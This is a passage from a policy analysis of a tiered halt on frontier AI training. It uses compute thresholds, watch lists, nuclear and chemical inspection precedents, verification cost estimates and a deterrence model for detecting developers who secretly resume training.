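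This argument is strongest when the developers behind B are close together. If C is within one response time of the trigger, the regulator can't safely deal with B before C. In the example, with methods improving 6x a year, C needs 7.3 months to reach the trigger from a distance of 8, so strict checks on B alone would be enough at first.

### Automatic or discretionary escalation

Published proposals mostly leave the decision to people. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates AI models, to draw up risk thresholds in advance, but crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources away from automated AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", although it says governments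 may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

Discretion makes sense when the signals are unreliable. An automatic rule would halt a developer whose large run had used poor methods, and companies would soon learn to stay just under its threshold. But with discretion, officials would have to decide whether to widen the halt when they were under the most pressure, with B about to overtake A and both companies lobbying.

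Who votes also matters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives control to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, so that few parties have to agree before the rules can change. The council could act quickly if both governments wanted to, but if each had a veto, either could protect its own companies by blocking a decision.

Rules set in advance may also be easier to agree on. The Institute for Progress notes that some disagreements about slowing AI research come from different predictions of how far automation will go, and suggests that concrete thresholds could help the two sides compromise. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can accept a strict rule because they don't expect it ever to apply.

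The two approaches can work together. Strict checks could begin automatically as soon as a developer crossed the trigger, along with a temporary stop to any run that might reach it. Officials would then have a month to confirm or cancel the stop. The decision would no longer use up part of the warning time, so the response would take four months with quarterly reports and two with monthly ones. Four months fits within the 4.4-month margin, unlike the previous five. The law would still have to settle what happens if officials fail to decide. If the stop lapses, B gains by delaying the vote, but if it continues, a deadlocked council could keep B closed indefinitely without finding that its model was dangerous.

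### Leaving the watch list and ending the halt

A developer should be able to leave the watch list by selling its chips or giving up frontier training. The regulator could add developers at a distance of 10 but release them only after they had stayed beyond 15 for two quarters, so that they don't move on and off the list with every new estimate. A developer placed under strict checks because of a false alarm should return to light checks once inspectors have explained the signal and thoroughly tested the developer's best model.

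Ending the halt itself is harder. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. Finke then rated several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious AI incidents is better evidence, but it may not show that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

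The only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy is progress in safety research and in society's preparations, and it is hard to define. One possible test is whether skilled attackers can make a model produce harmful output. In a case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on one system, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator that had relied on the first result would have ended the halt too early.

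Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this notice period so that members could stay ahead of an outside country that had just begun to build a large data centre.

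A tiered halt can't stay tiered for anything close to five years. If methods improve 6x a year and runs grow fivefold, B reaches the trigger after about three months, C after seven and D after 14. The halt will then cover all four developers, unless the regulator has already accepted A's safeguards. The tiers delay a universal halt and give inspectors time to prepare for it.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

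One proposal would base the limit on breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, it means the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. A model that is harmless in itself could then be over the limit because it would help a rogue developer build a dangerous one too quickly.

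The target breakout time is two to three years, which leaves enough margin for error that the true figure should be at least one year and slow institutions have time to react. The limit would change with circumstances. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authorities might withdraw the most capable permitted model. They could also reduce the number of chips that any company may own, because breakout from a given model takes longer with fewer chips.

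This fits the timing condition well, because both compare the time to danger with the time to respond. It also covers AI systems that speed up AI research. Clymer and colleagues define one of their thresholds similarly: a developer crosses it when its AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computation of a frontier training run.

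But the target is very hard to meet. If training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become six times as efficient, a breakout time of one year requires developers to stay a factor of 30 below the dangerous level, and two years requires a factor of 900. If A's 10²⁷ FLOP marks the dangerous level, the two-year limit is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. All four developers in the example would be far over it. If the size of runs were frozen while efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the two-year factor would fall to 36, but A, B and C would still be over the limit.

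Requiring a long enough breakout time might even force companies to destroy models they already have, including GPT-6. Barnett points out that nobody can verify the deletion of every copy. Destroying these models also couldn't set capabilities back much further than the best open-weight models, which anyone can keep. Breakout time is therefore more practical for setting the approach line than for limiting the whole industry. The regulator could aim for a few months instead of years, and move the line whenever new chips or methods shortened that time.

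### A trigger crossed with far less compute

Suppose D, which has no new duties at a distance of 50, trains its latest model with only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and discovers that it has the trigger ability. None of the signals would have caught this, because the run was too small to require notice and needed few chips, and D didn't have to take the test. The regulator would depend on D to report it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rapidly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks from capabilities that AI-accelerated research produces, including capabilities of models they use only internally. In a tiered halt, that duty would have to cover developers outside the watch list and any model with the trigger ability.

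D would have to halt, and the regulator would have to measure everyone's distance from D's run instead of A's. Every distance would shrink by a factor of 50, from 2.5 to 0.05 for B and from 8 to 0.16 for C, so both would be past any approach line. The watch list would extend down to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and take in the developers of models the size of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If B had 300,000 H100s and knew D's method, it could repeat the run in just over two days, too quickly for any reporting schedule to catch.

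The right response depends on how D reached the capability with so little compute. If D trained its model on answers from A's model, the run doesn't prove that 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough without a teacher model. The regulator could restrict sales of A's model and test other models trained on its answers. If D invented a better training method, the other developers lack only that method. Inspectors could put B and C under strict checks, require approval for any run above D's level and keep the method confidential. This might work for a few months, until somebody else discovered the method or D's staff took it to another employer. If D had already published the method, the regulator would have to halt every developer with enough chips to use it.

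Later discoveries could further reduce the computation required. Barnett argues that limits based on computation would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. He warns that governments may get no clear sign before they lose the ability to intervene, so he recommends acting early. Scher and colleagues likewise prefer a low limit from the start. In a tiered halt, a low limit would mean moving the approach line further from the trigger, lengthening the watch list and inspecting more harmless companies.

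## How nuclear and chemical inspections are graded

A regulator running a tiered halt could draw on two existing systems of graded inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to bombs, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they don't make or keep chemical weapons. Both concentrate their inspections on whatever is closest to a weapon, with one large exception for the countries that already have nuclear bombs.

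### Nuclear material and the time to a bomb

For each kind of nuclear material, the IAEA sets a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

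The agency also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the country has already built the factories, tested the process and made the rest of the device. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, and the agency uses this principle to set a timeliness goal for each type of material.

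| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals don't guarantee a warning. A country that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. The goals also cover only detection, not the time governments would need to respond.

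The same method gives inspection intervals for a tiered halt. If each year methods improve 6x and training runs grow 5x, B, C and D need about 3.2, 7.3 and 14 months to reach the trigger. If the regulator needs two months to decide on a halt and carry it out, inspectors have 1.2 months to notice a change at B, 5.3 months at C and about a year at D. Monthly, quarterly and roughly yearly checks, which are also the IAEA's intervals, would be enough at first. Each developer would need more frequent checks as it approached the trigger.

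The IAEA also decides how likely its inspectors should be to detect a diversion. For checks of a country's nuclear accounts by sampling, the 2001 glossary sets that chance at 90% for the high level and 20% for the low one, with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. A regulator could make a similar choice for the project samples that Dean and Larsen propose. If a tenth of the computing outside the capability category were mislabelled, inspectors would need 22 random draws for a 90% chance of including a mislabelled project, but only three for a chance above 20%. The regulator could use the larger sample at A and the smaller one wherever it could examine a watched developer's records.

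Besides closeness to a bomb, the IAEA considers evidence about each country as a whole. It began doing this in the 1990s, after secret nuclear work was discovered in countries under inspection. Until then, it had concentrated on declared sites. If it finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material in a country that has accepted wider access, it can reduce some inspections there. A regulator could similarly visit an AI developer less often if purchase records and cloud bills confirmed what the developer had declared about its chips.

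Countries that already have nuclear weapons are an exception and face lighter checks. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's findings for China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States covered only selected facilities. Each government offers a list of facilities for the agency to choose from, and may later withdraw material as its agreement allows. A tiered halt would do the reverse, with the strictest checks on the developer that had already crossed the capability trigger. Nuclear inspection is therefore a precedent for monitoring the developers close behind, but not for halting the one that crossed.

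### Exemptions for countries with little material

Many countries have almost no nuclear material, so full inspections there would waste effort. Since 1974 they have been able to sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed inspection rules. The Arms Control Association gives the limit as 1 kg of plutonium or larger amounts of uranium, depending on its type. The plutonium limit is an eighth of a significant quantity, so a country at the limit is about as far from one bomb's worth as C is from A's training run.

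The original small quantities protocol suspended both a country's first report of its nuclear material and the inspections that could have checked it, as Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*. The IAEA therefore couldn't verify that a country qualified for the exemption, and accepted that it did unless other information raised doubts.

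In 2005 the IAEA's board concluded that the protocol was a weakness in the system. The agency announced at the time that 76 countries had one in force. Under the revised text, published in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), countries must report their material and accept inspections. The full rules return once a country exceeds the limits or decides to build a nuclear facility. It must notify the agency of a decision to build at once, and of plans to exceed the limits before it does so.

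Saudi Arabia's case shows why the decision to build matters. The IAEA's board approved the country's protocol in 2005, a few months before the board stopped accepting the old text. Under that text, the exemption ended only when a country exceeded the limits or put nuclear material in a facility. Saudi Arabia could therefore build its first research reactor, a small one in Riyadh, and keep the exemption as long as the reactor had no fuel. In 2024, it asked the agency to end the protocol.

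For a tiered halt, the revised protocol supports requiring even developers below the watch list, such as D, to declare their chips. It also suggests that they should report when they order enough chips, or approve a large enough data centre, to put them on the watch list. If D reported only after a new data centre was running, the regulator would lose months of warning.

The protocol is a poor model for updating the rules, however. The board could refuse new agreements based on the old text, but it needed each country's consent to change an existing one. In June 2020, almost 15 years after the board had found the old text inadequate, 31 countries still had it and 63 were using the revised version, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 核物質管理センター (2022). A compute limit could be out of date in one year, so the regulator would need the power to lower it without seeking every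 developer's or government's consent again.

### Chemicals graded by use and danger

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces through inspections, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists called schedules. The UK government (2016) tells companies that the order is roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains known weapons and their close relatives. One reason for including a chemical is that it can be turned into a Schedule 1 weapon in a single final step, according to the *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more ordinary uses.

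Every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to routine inspection, according to a US rule in the Federal Register (1999). For other chemicals, the treaty sets a yearly quantity above which a plant must be declared, and usually a higher one above which inspectors may visit.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above | Limit on routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, one specially marked toxic chemical | 1 kg | 10 kg | Two a year per site |
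| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Yearly national limit |
| Most unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Yearly national limit |

The threshold for inspection is generally ten times the threshold for declaration, according to NACWC's *Thresholds*. This gap lets inspectors see which plants are approaching the inspection level without visiting them all. A tiered halt would have the same gap if developers declared runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and the watch list began at 10²⁶. But a developer whose effective compute grew thirtyfold a year would cross that gap in about eight months, so yearly declarations would be too slow. The treaty partly addresses this problem for Schedule 2 by requiring countries to declare additional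 planned activity at least five days before it begins.

The treaty also limits the burden on industry. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a country's annual inspections for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined are capped at three plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would get no more than eight inspections a year, so each site could expect one about every 12 years. These plants are far from producing a weapon, but a developer three months from the trigger would need much more frequent inspections.

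The Schedule 2 limit is closer to what a watch list might need. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows two visits a year of up to 96 hours each, with at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors must choose dates that the plant can't predict. If B secretly trained for 110 days in a year with two randomly timed visits, the chance of at least one falling during the run would be only about 51%, and inspectors would still have to recognise the training. Two visits could therefore supplement the monthly checks, but not replace them. The treaty's limit doesn't apply to special inspections that another country demands, and a regulator would need a similar exception for suspicious signals.

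Technical analysis alone can't settle how many inspections are enough. War on the Rocks recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept. That disagreement helped prevent a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

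The convention's rules for former weapons plants are the best precedent for A's halt. Under the OPCW's text of the convention, a country must disconnect the production equipment, seal the pipes, block road and rail access for heavy transport, and keep people out of the buildings except for agreed work. It may do only safety maintenance, which inspectors monitor. If it temporarily converts a plant into one that destroys weapons, restarting production there must take at least as long as it would at a closed plant.

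A regulator could apply this last rule to A's data centres. Inspectors could have A remove some of the fast connections between chips that large training runs need. The chips could still serve customers, but restarting a large run would take weeks of visible work. A might still be able to run smaller jobs, including some post-training. The comparison with weapons plants is also limited, because the convention requires countries to destroy the plants eventually, whereas A expects to resume training and would resist any measure that made this expensive.

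### A year's warning in the Iran deal

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers aimed for a breakout time (the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb) of at least a year, so that other governments could detect an attempt and respond. The deal limited Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges, its uranium stockpile and its enrichment level, and gave the IAEA extra access to check compliance.

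The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Iran ended the extra access in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that the breakout time had fallen from at least a year to one or two weeks. Further enrichment had left less time to respond to a breakout, and the loss of monitoring had made one harder and slower to detect.

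After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to them. Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's 3.67% limit, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers on the IAEA's board complained in November 2026 that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half. The agency normally aims to verify such material every month. In the quarter before the complaint, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which was less urgent to check than the bombed sites.

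Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the declaration was of little help without a visit. Inspectors had planned to go there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

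The deal supports setting the approach line by working backwards from the time needed to respond. Its collapse is also a reason to plan for losing access. Inspectors who return to Iran can at least try to find the uranium and weigh it. If inspectors left B for six months and came back to find all its chips in place, they still wouldn't know whether B had repeated A's run. Recording devices that kept working while the inspectors were away would therefore matter more for chips than for uranium, though B could switch them off, as Iran did with the cameras.

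### Limits of the comparison

The 2001 and 2022 IAEA glossaries both put the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year. If the plutonium requirement fell sixfold a year, it would be 1.3 kg after one year and about 220 grams after two, and countries that had never been close to a bomb would have enough plutonium for one. Falling computation needs can bring a developer closer to the trigger even if everyone follows the rules and no one buys chips, unlike in Iran, where breakout time shrank because the country enriched more uranium.

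Nuclear accounting also relies on diverted material going missing, but a chip used for forbidden training stays in its rack. The closer nuclear parallel is a declared reactor that secretly makes plutonium, which inspectors can't rule out by counting reactors.

Ownership is another difference. The IAEA makes agreements with governments, which are responsible for nuclear material throughout their territory, while companies and cloud providers hold most of the relevant chips. A national regulator could search or fine a company directly, which the IAEA can't do. But a company can split a training run between firms or countries, and War on the Rocks notes that this makes it hard to decide who is responsible. The chemical treaty is a closer match because it reaches private factories through national laws, but a factory can't move production abroad as quickly as a company can move a training run.

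Some older arms agreements also depended on rivals accepting that neither would gain a decisive advantage. War on the Rocks points out that an AI leader expecting a lasting monopoly might have no comparable reason to accept limits.

Checking computation is also less developed than checking nuclear material. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments couldn't yet verify an agreement regulating what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that methods improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many sites, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling plutonium in these respects. The tiers in the four-developer example last only about 14 months, so most of the equipment for strict checks would have to exist before anyone crossed the trigger.

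## How the verification burden grows with the watch list

A tiered halt costs money before any developer crosses the trigger, because inspectors and equipment must be ready by then. The verification burden has four parts: strict checks on each halted developer, light checks on each watched one, the search for undeclared compute, and keeping staff, equipment and chip records ready for escalation to stricter checks. No government has had to budget for such a scheme, so the example below uses invented units.

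Suppose a year of strict checks on one developer costs 100 units, a year of light checks costs 10, and a year of searching the world for undeclared compute costs 300. One developer has crossed the trigger and eight others are on the watch list. Verifying a halt by only the developer that crossed costs 100. The tiered design adds light checks on the other eight and costs 180. A worldwide halt puts all nine under strict checks and adds the search, for a total of 1,200.

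The figure of 180 assumes that the tiers last all year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the halt widens to everyone after six months. A year with escalation costs 690, made up of 90 for the first half and 600 for the second. The expected cost is the average of 180 and 690, or 435. More generally,

expected cost = 180 + *p* × *s* × 1,020

where *p* is the chance of escalation and *s* is the share of the year left when it happens. If escalation is certain and comes after three months, the tiered design costs 945, so most of the saving has gone.

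The saving also depends on strict checks being burdensome. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that they needn't be. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies and can read internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. The companies already keep most of these records, and AI agents could search them for the inspectors. If this cut the burden of a strict check from 100 units to 40, a worldwide halt would require 660 units and the tiered design 120. The saving would shrink from 1,020 units to 540, and governments would have less reason to use tiers. But the essay gives no staffing figures to support its claim that the burden would be low.

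### Costs that come before escalation

The total of 180 leaves out the search for undeclared developers and the work of keeping inspectors ready. A regulator that began hiring inspectors only when a watched developer crossed the approach line would probably still be training them when that developer reached the trigger. Suppose the regulator instead keeps a trained and equipped team for each of the eight watched developers, at 30 units per team a year. Suppose also that the search starts on the first day, since light checks can't find a developer that has declared nothing. The table adds both to the total. After escalation, the standby teams carry out the strict checks, so the 1,200 already includes them.

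| Design | Cost of a year without escalation | Expected cost with a 50% chance of escalation at mid-year |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered, checks only | 180 | 435 |
| Tiered, with the search from the start | 480 | 660 |
| Tiered, with the search and eight standby teams | 720 | 840 |
| Worldwide halt | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With everything included, the tiered design saves 30% of the cost of a worldwide halt, compared with 64% when it includes only the checks.

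The regulator could need all eight teams at once, because a leaked training method could bring all eight developers closer to the trigger in the same month. Their chances of needing strict checks are therefore not independent. If they were, and each developer had a 20% chance in a given quarter, three teams would be enough in 94% of quarters.

Equipment takes longer to prepare than staff. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but that most of the methods they review need years of research first. One of the more promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of its memory. They think engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That could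 be longer than the 14 months the tiers last in the four-developer example.

Some of this work has begun on a small scale. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system would check a developer's declared work by repeating some of the calculations. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such systems and publishes the results, including the failures. A regulator would need equipment that works across sites with hundreds of thousands of chips.

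The chip inventory also has to start early. Barnett argues that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because only a few factories make them. Every year without a register therefore adds to the stock that inspectors will have to trace later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. An inventory from the earlier date would have covered only 6% of the later total.

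Inspectors would also have to check chips that the developers don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Renting makes the inventory easier in one respect, because a few companies hold most of the records. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

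### Searching for undeclared compute

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A search that found 98% of them would miss 300,000, enough to repeat A's run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 110 days. A hidden project could therefore still defeat the halt, although its developer would need to bring those chips together under one team.

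AI Frontiers considers the search straightforward. Governments would require chip producers to hand over their sales records, then compare the totals with what developers have declared. Satellite images and electricity data would provide an extra check. Epoch AI has tried something similar using public information, and notes that a significant minority of chips falls into a category called "Other", that the estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and that the count often begins when the producer delivers to a server assembler. Weeks or months can pass before those chips are running in a data centre. Legal access to sales records would help governments with the first and last of these problems, but not with smuggling.

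Scher and Thiergart also prefer following chips from the factory to looking for secret buildings, partly because a developer can spread a training run over several sites. They suggest that inspectors may have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. If linking sites didn't reduce efficiency, 44 of that size could repeat A's run in five months. As training over long distances improves, inspectors have to cover smaller sites, and there are more of these, so the search takes more work.

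Research is even harder to find than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis showing that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But he points out that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a hidden team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas.

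The alternative is to monitor people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers could make a real difference at the frontier. Interviewing 10,000 of them twice a year would take 50 interviewers, each holding two interviews a day, 200 days a year. Rewards for whistleblowers can also be cheap for the public. The US financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from their tips, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Neither method would find AI agents doing the research by themselves.

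A tiered halt requires less searching for hidden work than a worldwide one. B and C may still do research, so inspectors only have to check whether A's researchers are continuing the prohibited work, at A or elsewhere. This search grows as the halt covers more developers. The search for large clusters does not depend on how many companies the regulator has halted, because a hidden developer could reach the trigger in any case.

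### How many developers would be on the list

The example assumed eight watched developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the best forecast of how crowded the frontier will be, but it counts AI models rather than companies. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models at least a tenth the size of the largest used about 90% of all training computation.

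Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, for every year from 2025 to 2028. The 90% interval for 2026 is 6 to 29, partly because nobody knows what share of the world's training computation the largest model will use. If one model uses half, few others can come near it. They tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts within a factor of ten (7, 19, 16 and 11) all fell inside the 90% intervals. This test was easy to pass because they had fitted the method to the same years and the interval for 2023 was wide, from 5 to 35.

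Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives lower figures from the same database. Since 2010, the median number of models above a tenth of the largest run's compute has been three a year. If the slow upward trend continues, there will be about seven in 2026 and 11 in 2030. Epoch AI's extreme scenarios for 2030 are 3 and 56.

A regulator would inspect developers, many of which release several models. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP through about mid-2025. They come from 12 developers, an average of almost three models each. At that ratio, 15 models a year would come from five or six developers, including the one that crossed the trigger.

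The list also lets us count developers directly. The table does this twice, using each developer's largest run with a published estimate: once as if Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) had set off the trigger, and once as if Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) had.

| Greatest distance on the watch list | New models in 2026, median and 90% interval (Kumar and Manning) | Other developers, measured from Grok 3 | Other developers, measured from Claude Opus 4 |
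|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 7 (2–16) | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 (6–29) | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 22 (11–46) | 8 | At least 11 |

Raising the watch list's limit from 10 to 32 adds four developers if Grok 3 is the triggering model: Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Mistral and Nvidia. In the invented units, light checks on these four add 40 to the verification burden, less than half the burden of one strict check. If the regulator also keeps a standby team for each, the wider list adds 160. The choice of triggering model matters just as much. Grok 3 was far larger than most models of its time, so few developers were close behind it. If Claude Opus 4 had been the triggering model, a limit of 10 would have covered twice as many developers as it does with Grok 3.

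These counts are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and several important models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. Where Epoch AI inferred a model's computation from its test scores, the typical error is a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could mean that Zhipu AI is at a distance of 6 from Grok 3, not 13, and belongs on the shorter list.

Kumar and Manning point out that a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, while a threshold set relative to the largest training run covers a steady number. In the tiered design, the watch list's threshold is relative only until a developer crosses the trigger, because the triggering run then becomes the fixed reference. If developer A crosses with a 10²⁷ FLOP run at the end of 2026 and the list covers models within a factor of ten of that run, it includes every model above 10²⁶ FLOP.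 Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 such models by the end of 2026, 47 by the end of 2027 and 81 by the end of 2028.

More efficient training methods would lengthen the list further. If efficiency improves sixfold in the first year, officials should lower the limit from 10²⁶ to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The median forecast is for 117 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2027, compared with 47 above 10²⁶. Many of these models would come from developers already on the list, so the number of developers would grow more slowly than the number of models. The forecast also assumes that none of the models are halted.

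Chip counts are more worrying. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025. The last column shows how long each would need to repeat A's run with half that capacity, at 35% of peak speed. Half is reasonable for OpenAI, which split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Days to repeat A's run with half |
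|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 38 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 42 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 56 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 66 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 108 |

The largest of the five developers has less than three times the capacity of the smallest. If strict checks begin at 217,000 H100s, the level worked out earlier for a five-month response, all five would be over the approach line on the day one of them crossed the trigger, even counting only half their chips. Strict checks on all five would require 500 units, compared with 140 for one strict check and four light ones. The tiers would then mainly separate these five from smaller developers. A regulator could keep the big developers under light checks only if it had another way to verify what their chips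 were doing, such as the recording devices that inspectors open later.

### Why close rivals cost the most to watch

So far we have assumed that every light check takes the same resources, but a developer close to the trigger needs more frequent and more reliable checks than one far behind. Gan shows how quickly this requirement grows, using a game between two countries that have agreed to pause but can each secretly resume. In Gan's illustration, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if the two end up racing, which also happens when one catches the other cheating.

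If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, and a response would still help for *w* months, cheating goes unnoticed for long enough with probability e^(−*mw*). Its expected payoff is therefore

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

The monitoring needed is inversely proportional to the response window, so halving the window doubles the monitoring. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and is six months behind leaves a window of 4.4 months, so deterring it requires 0.087 findings a month.

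Cooperating instead of racing raises each country's payoff by 1.5, but monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers it by 27 × *m*, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. That rate is enough for the 12-month window but not for the 4.4-month one, and the shortest window that works is 6.9 months. If monitoring lowered the payoff by half as much, the limit would double to 0.111, and even the close rivals could agree. Gan chose these values for illustration, and the reduction for monitoring leaves out the secrets that inspections expose.

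Deterrence in this sense is weak. At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover cheating, and 68% of attempts would succeed. A country that reasons as the model assumes would still decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. To catch 90% of attempts in time, a regulator would need six times as much monitoring, or 2.3/*w* findings a month instead of 0.383/*w*.

In Gan's model both countries have stopped, but watched developers may keep advancing up to the approach line. Inspectors have to tell permitted progress from hidden progress, which is harder than detecting whether there is any progress. The window also closes much faster than in Gan's model, where only the accumulation of chips shortens it, because a watched developer that keeps training gets a month closer to the trigger every month. But a domestic regulator doesn't need the developer's consent,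 so its budget and the law limit its monitoring, rather than what the developer would agree to pay.

The table applies the formula to the four-developer example, with methods improving sixfold and training runs growing fivefold each year, and two months set aside to decide on a halt and carry it out. It assumes that a company is as tempted to cheat as Gan's countries are, which nobody has measured.

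| Developer | Months to the trigger | Window for finding hidden progress (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| C | 7.3 | 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| D | 13.8 | 11.8 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

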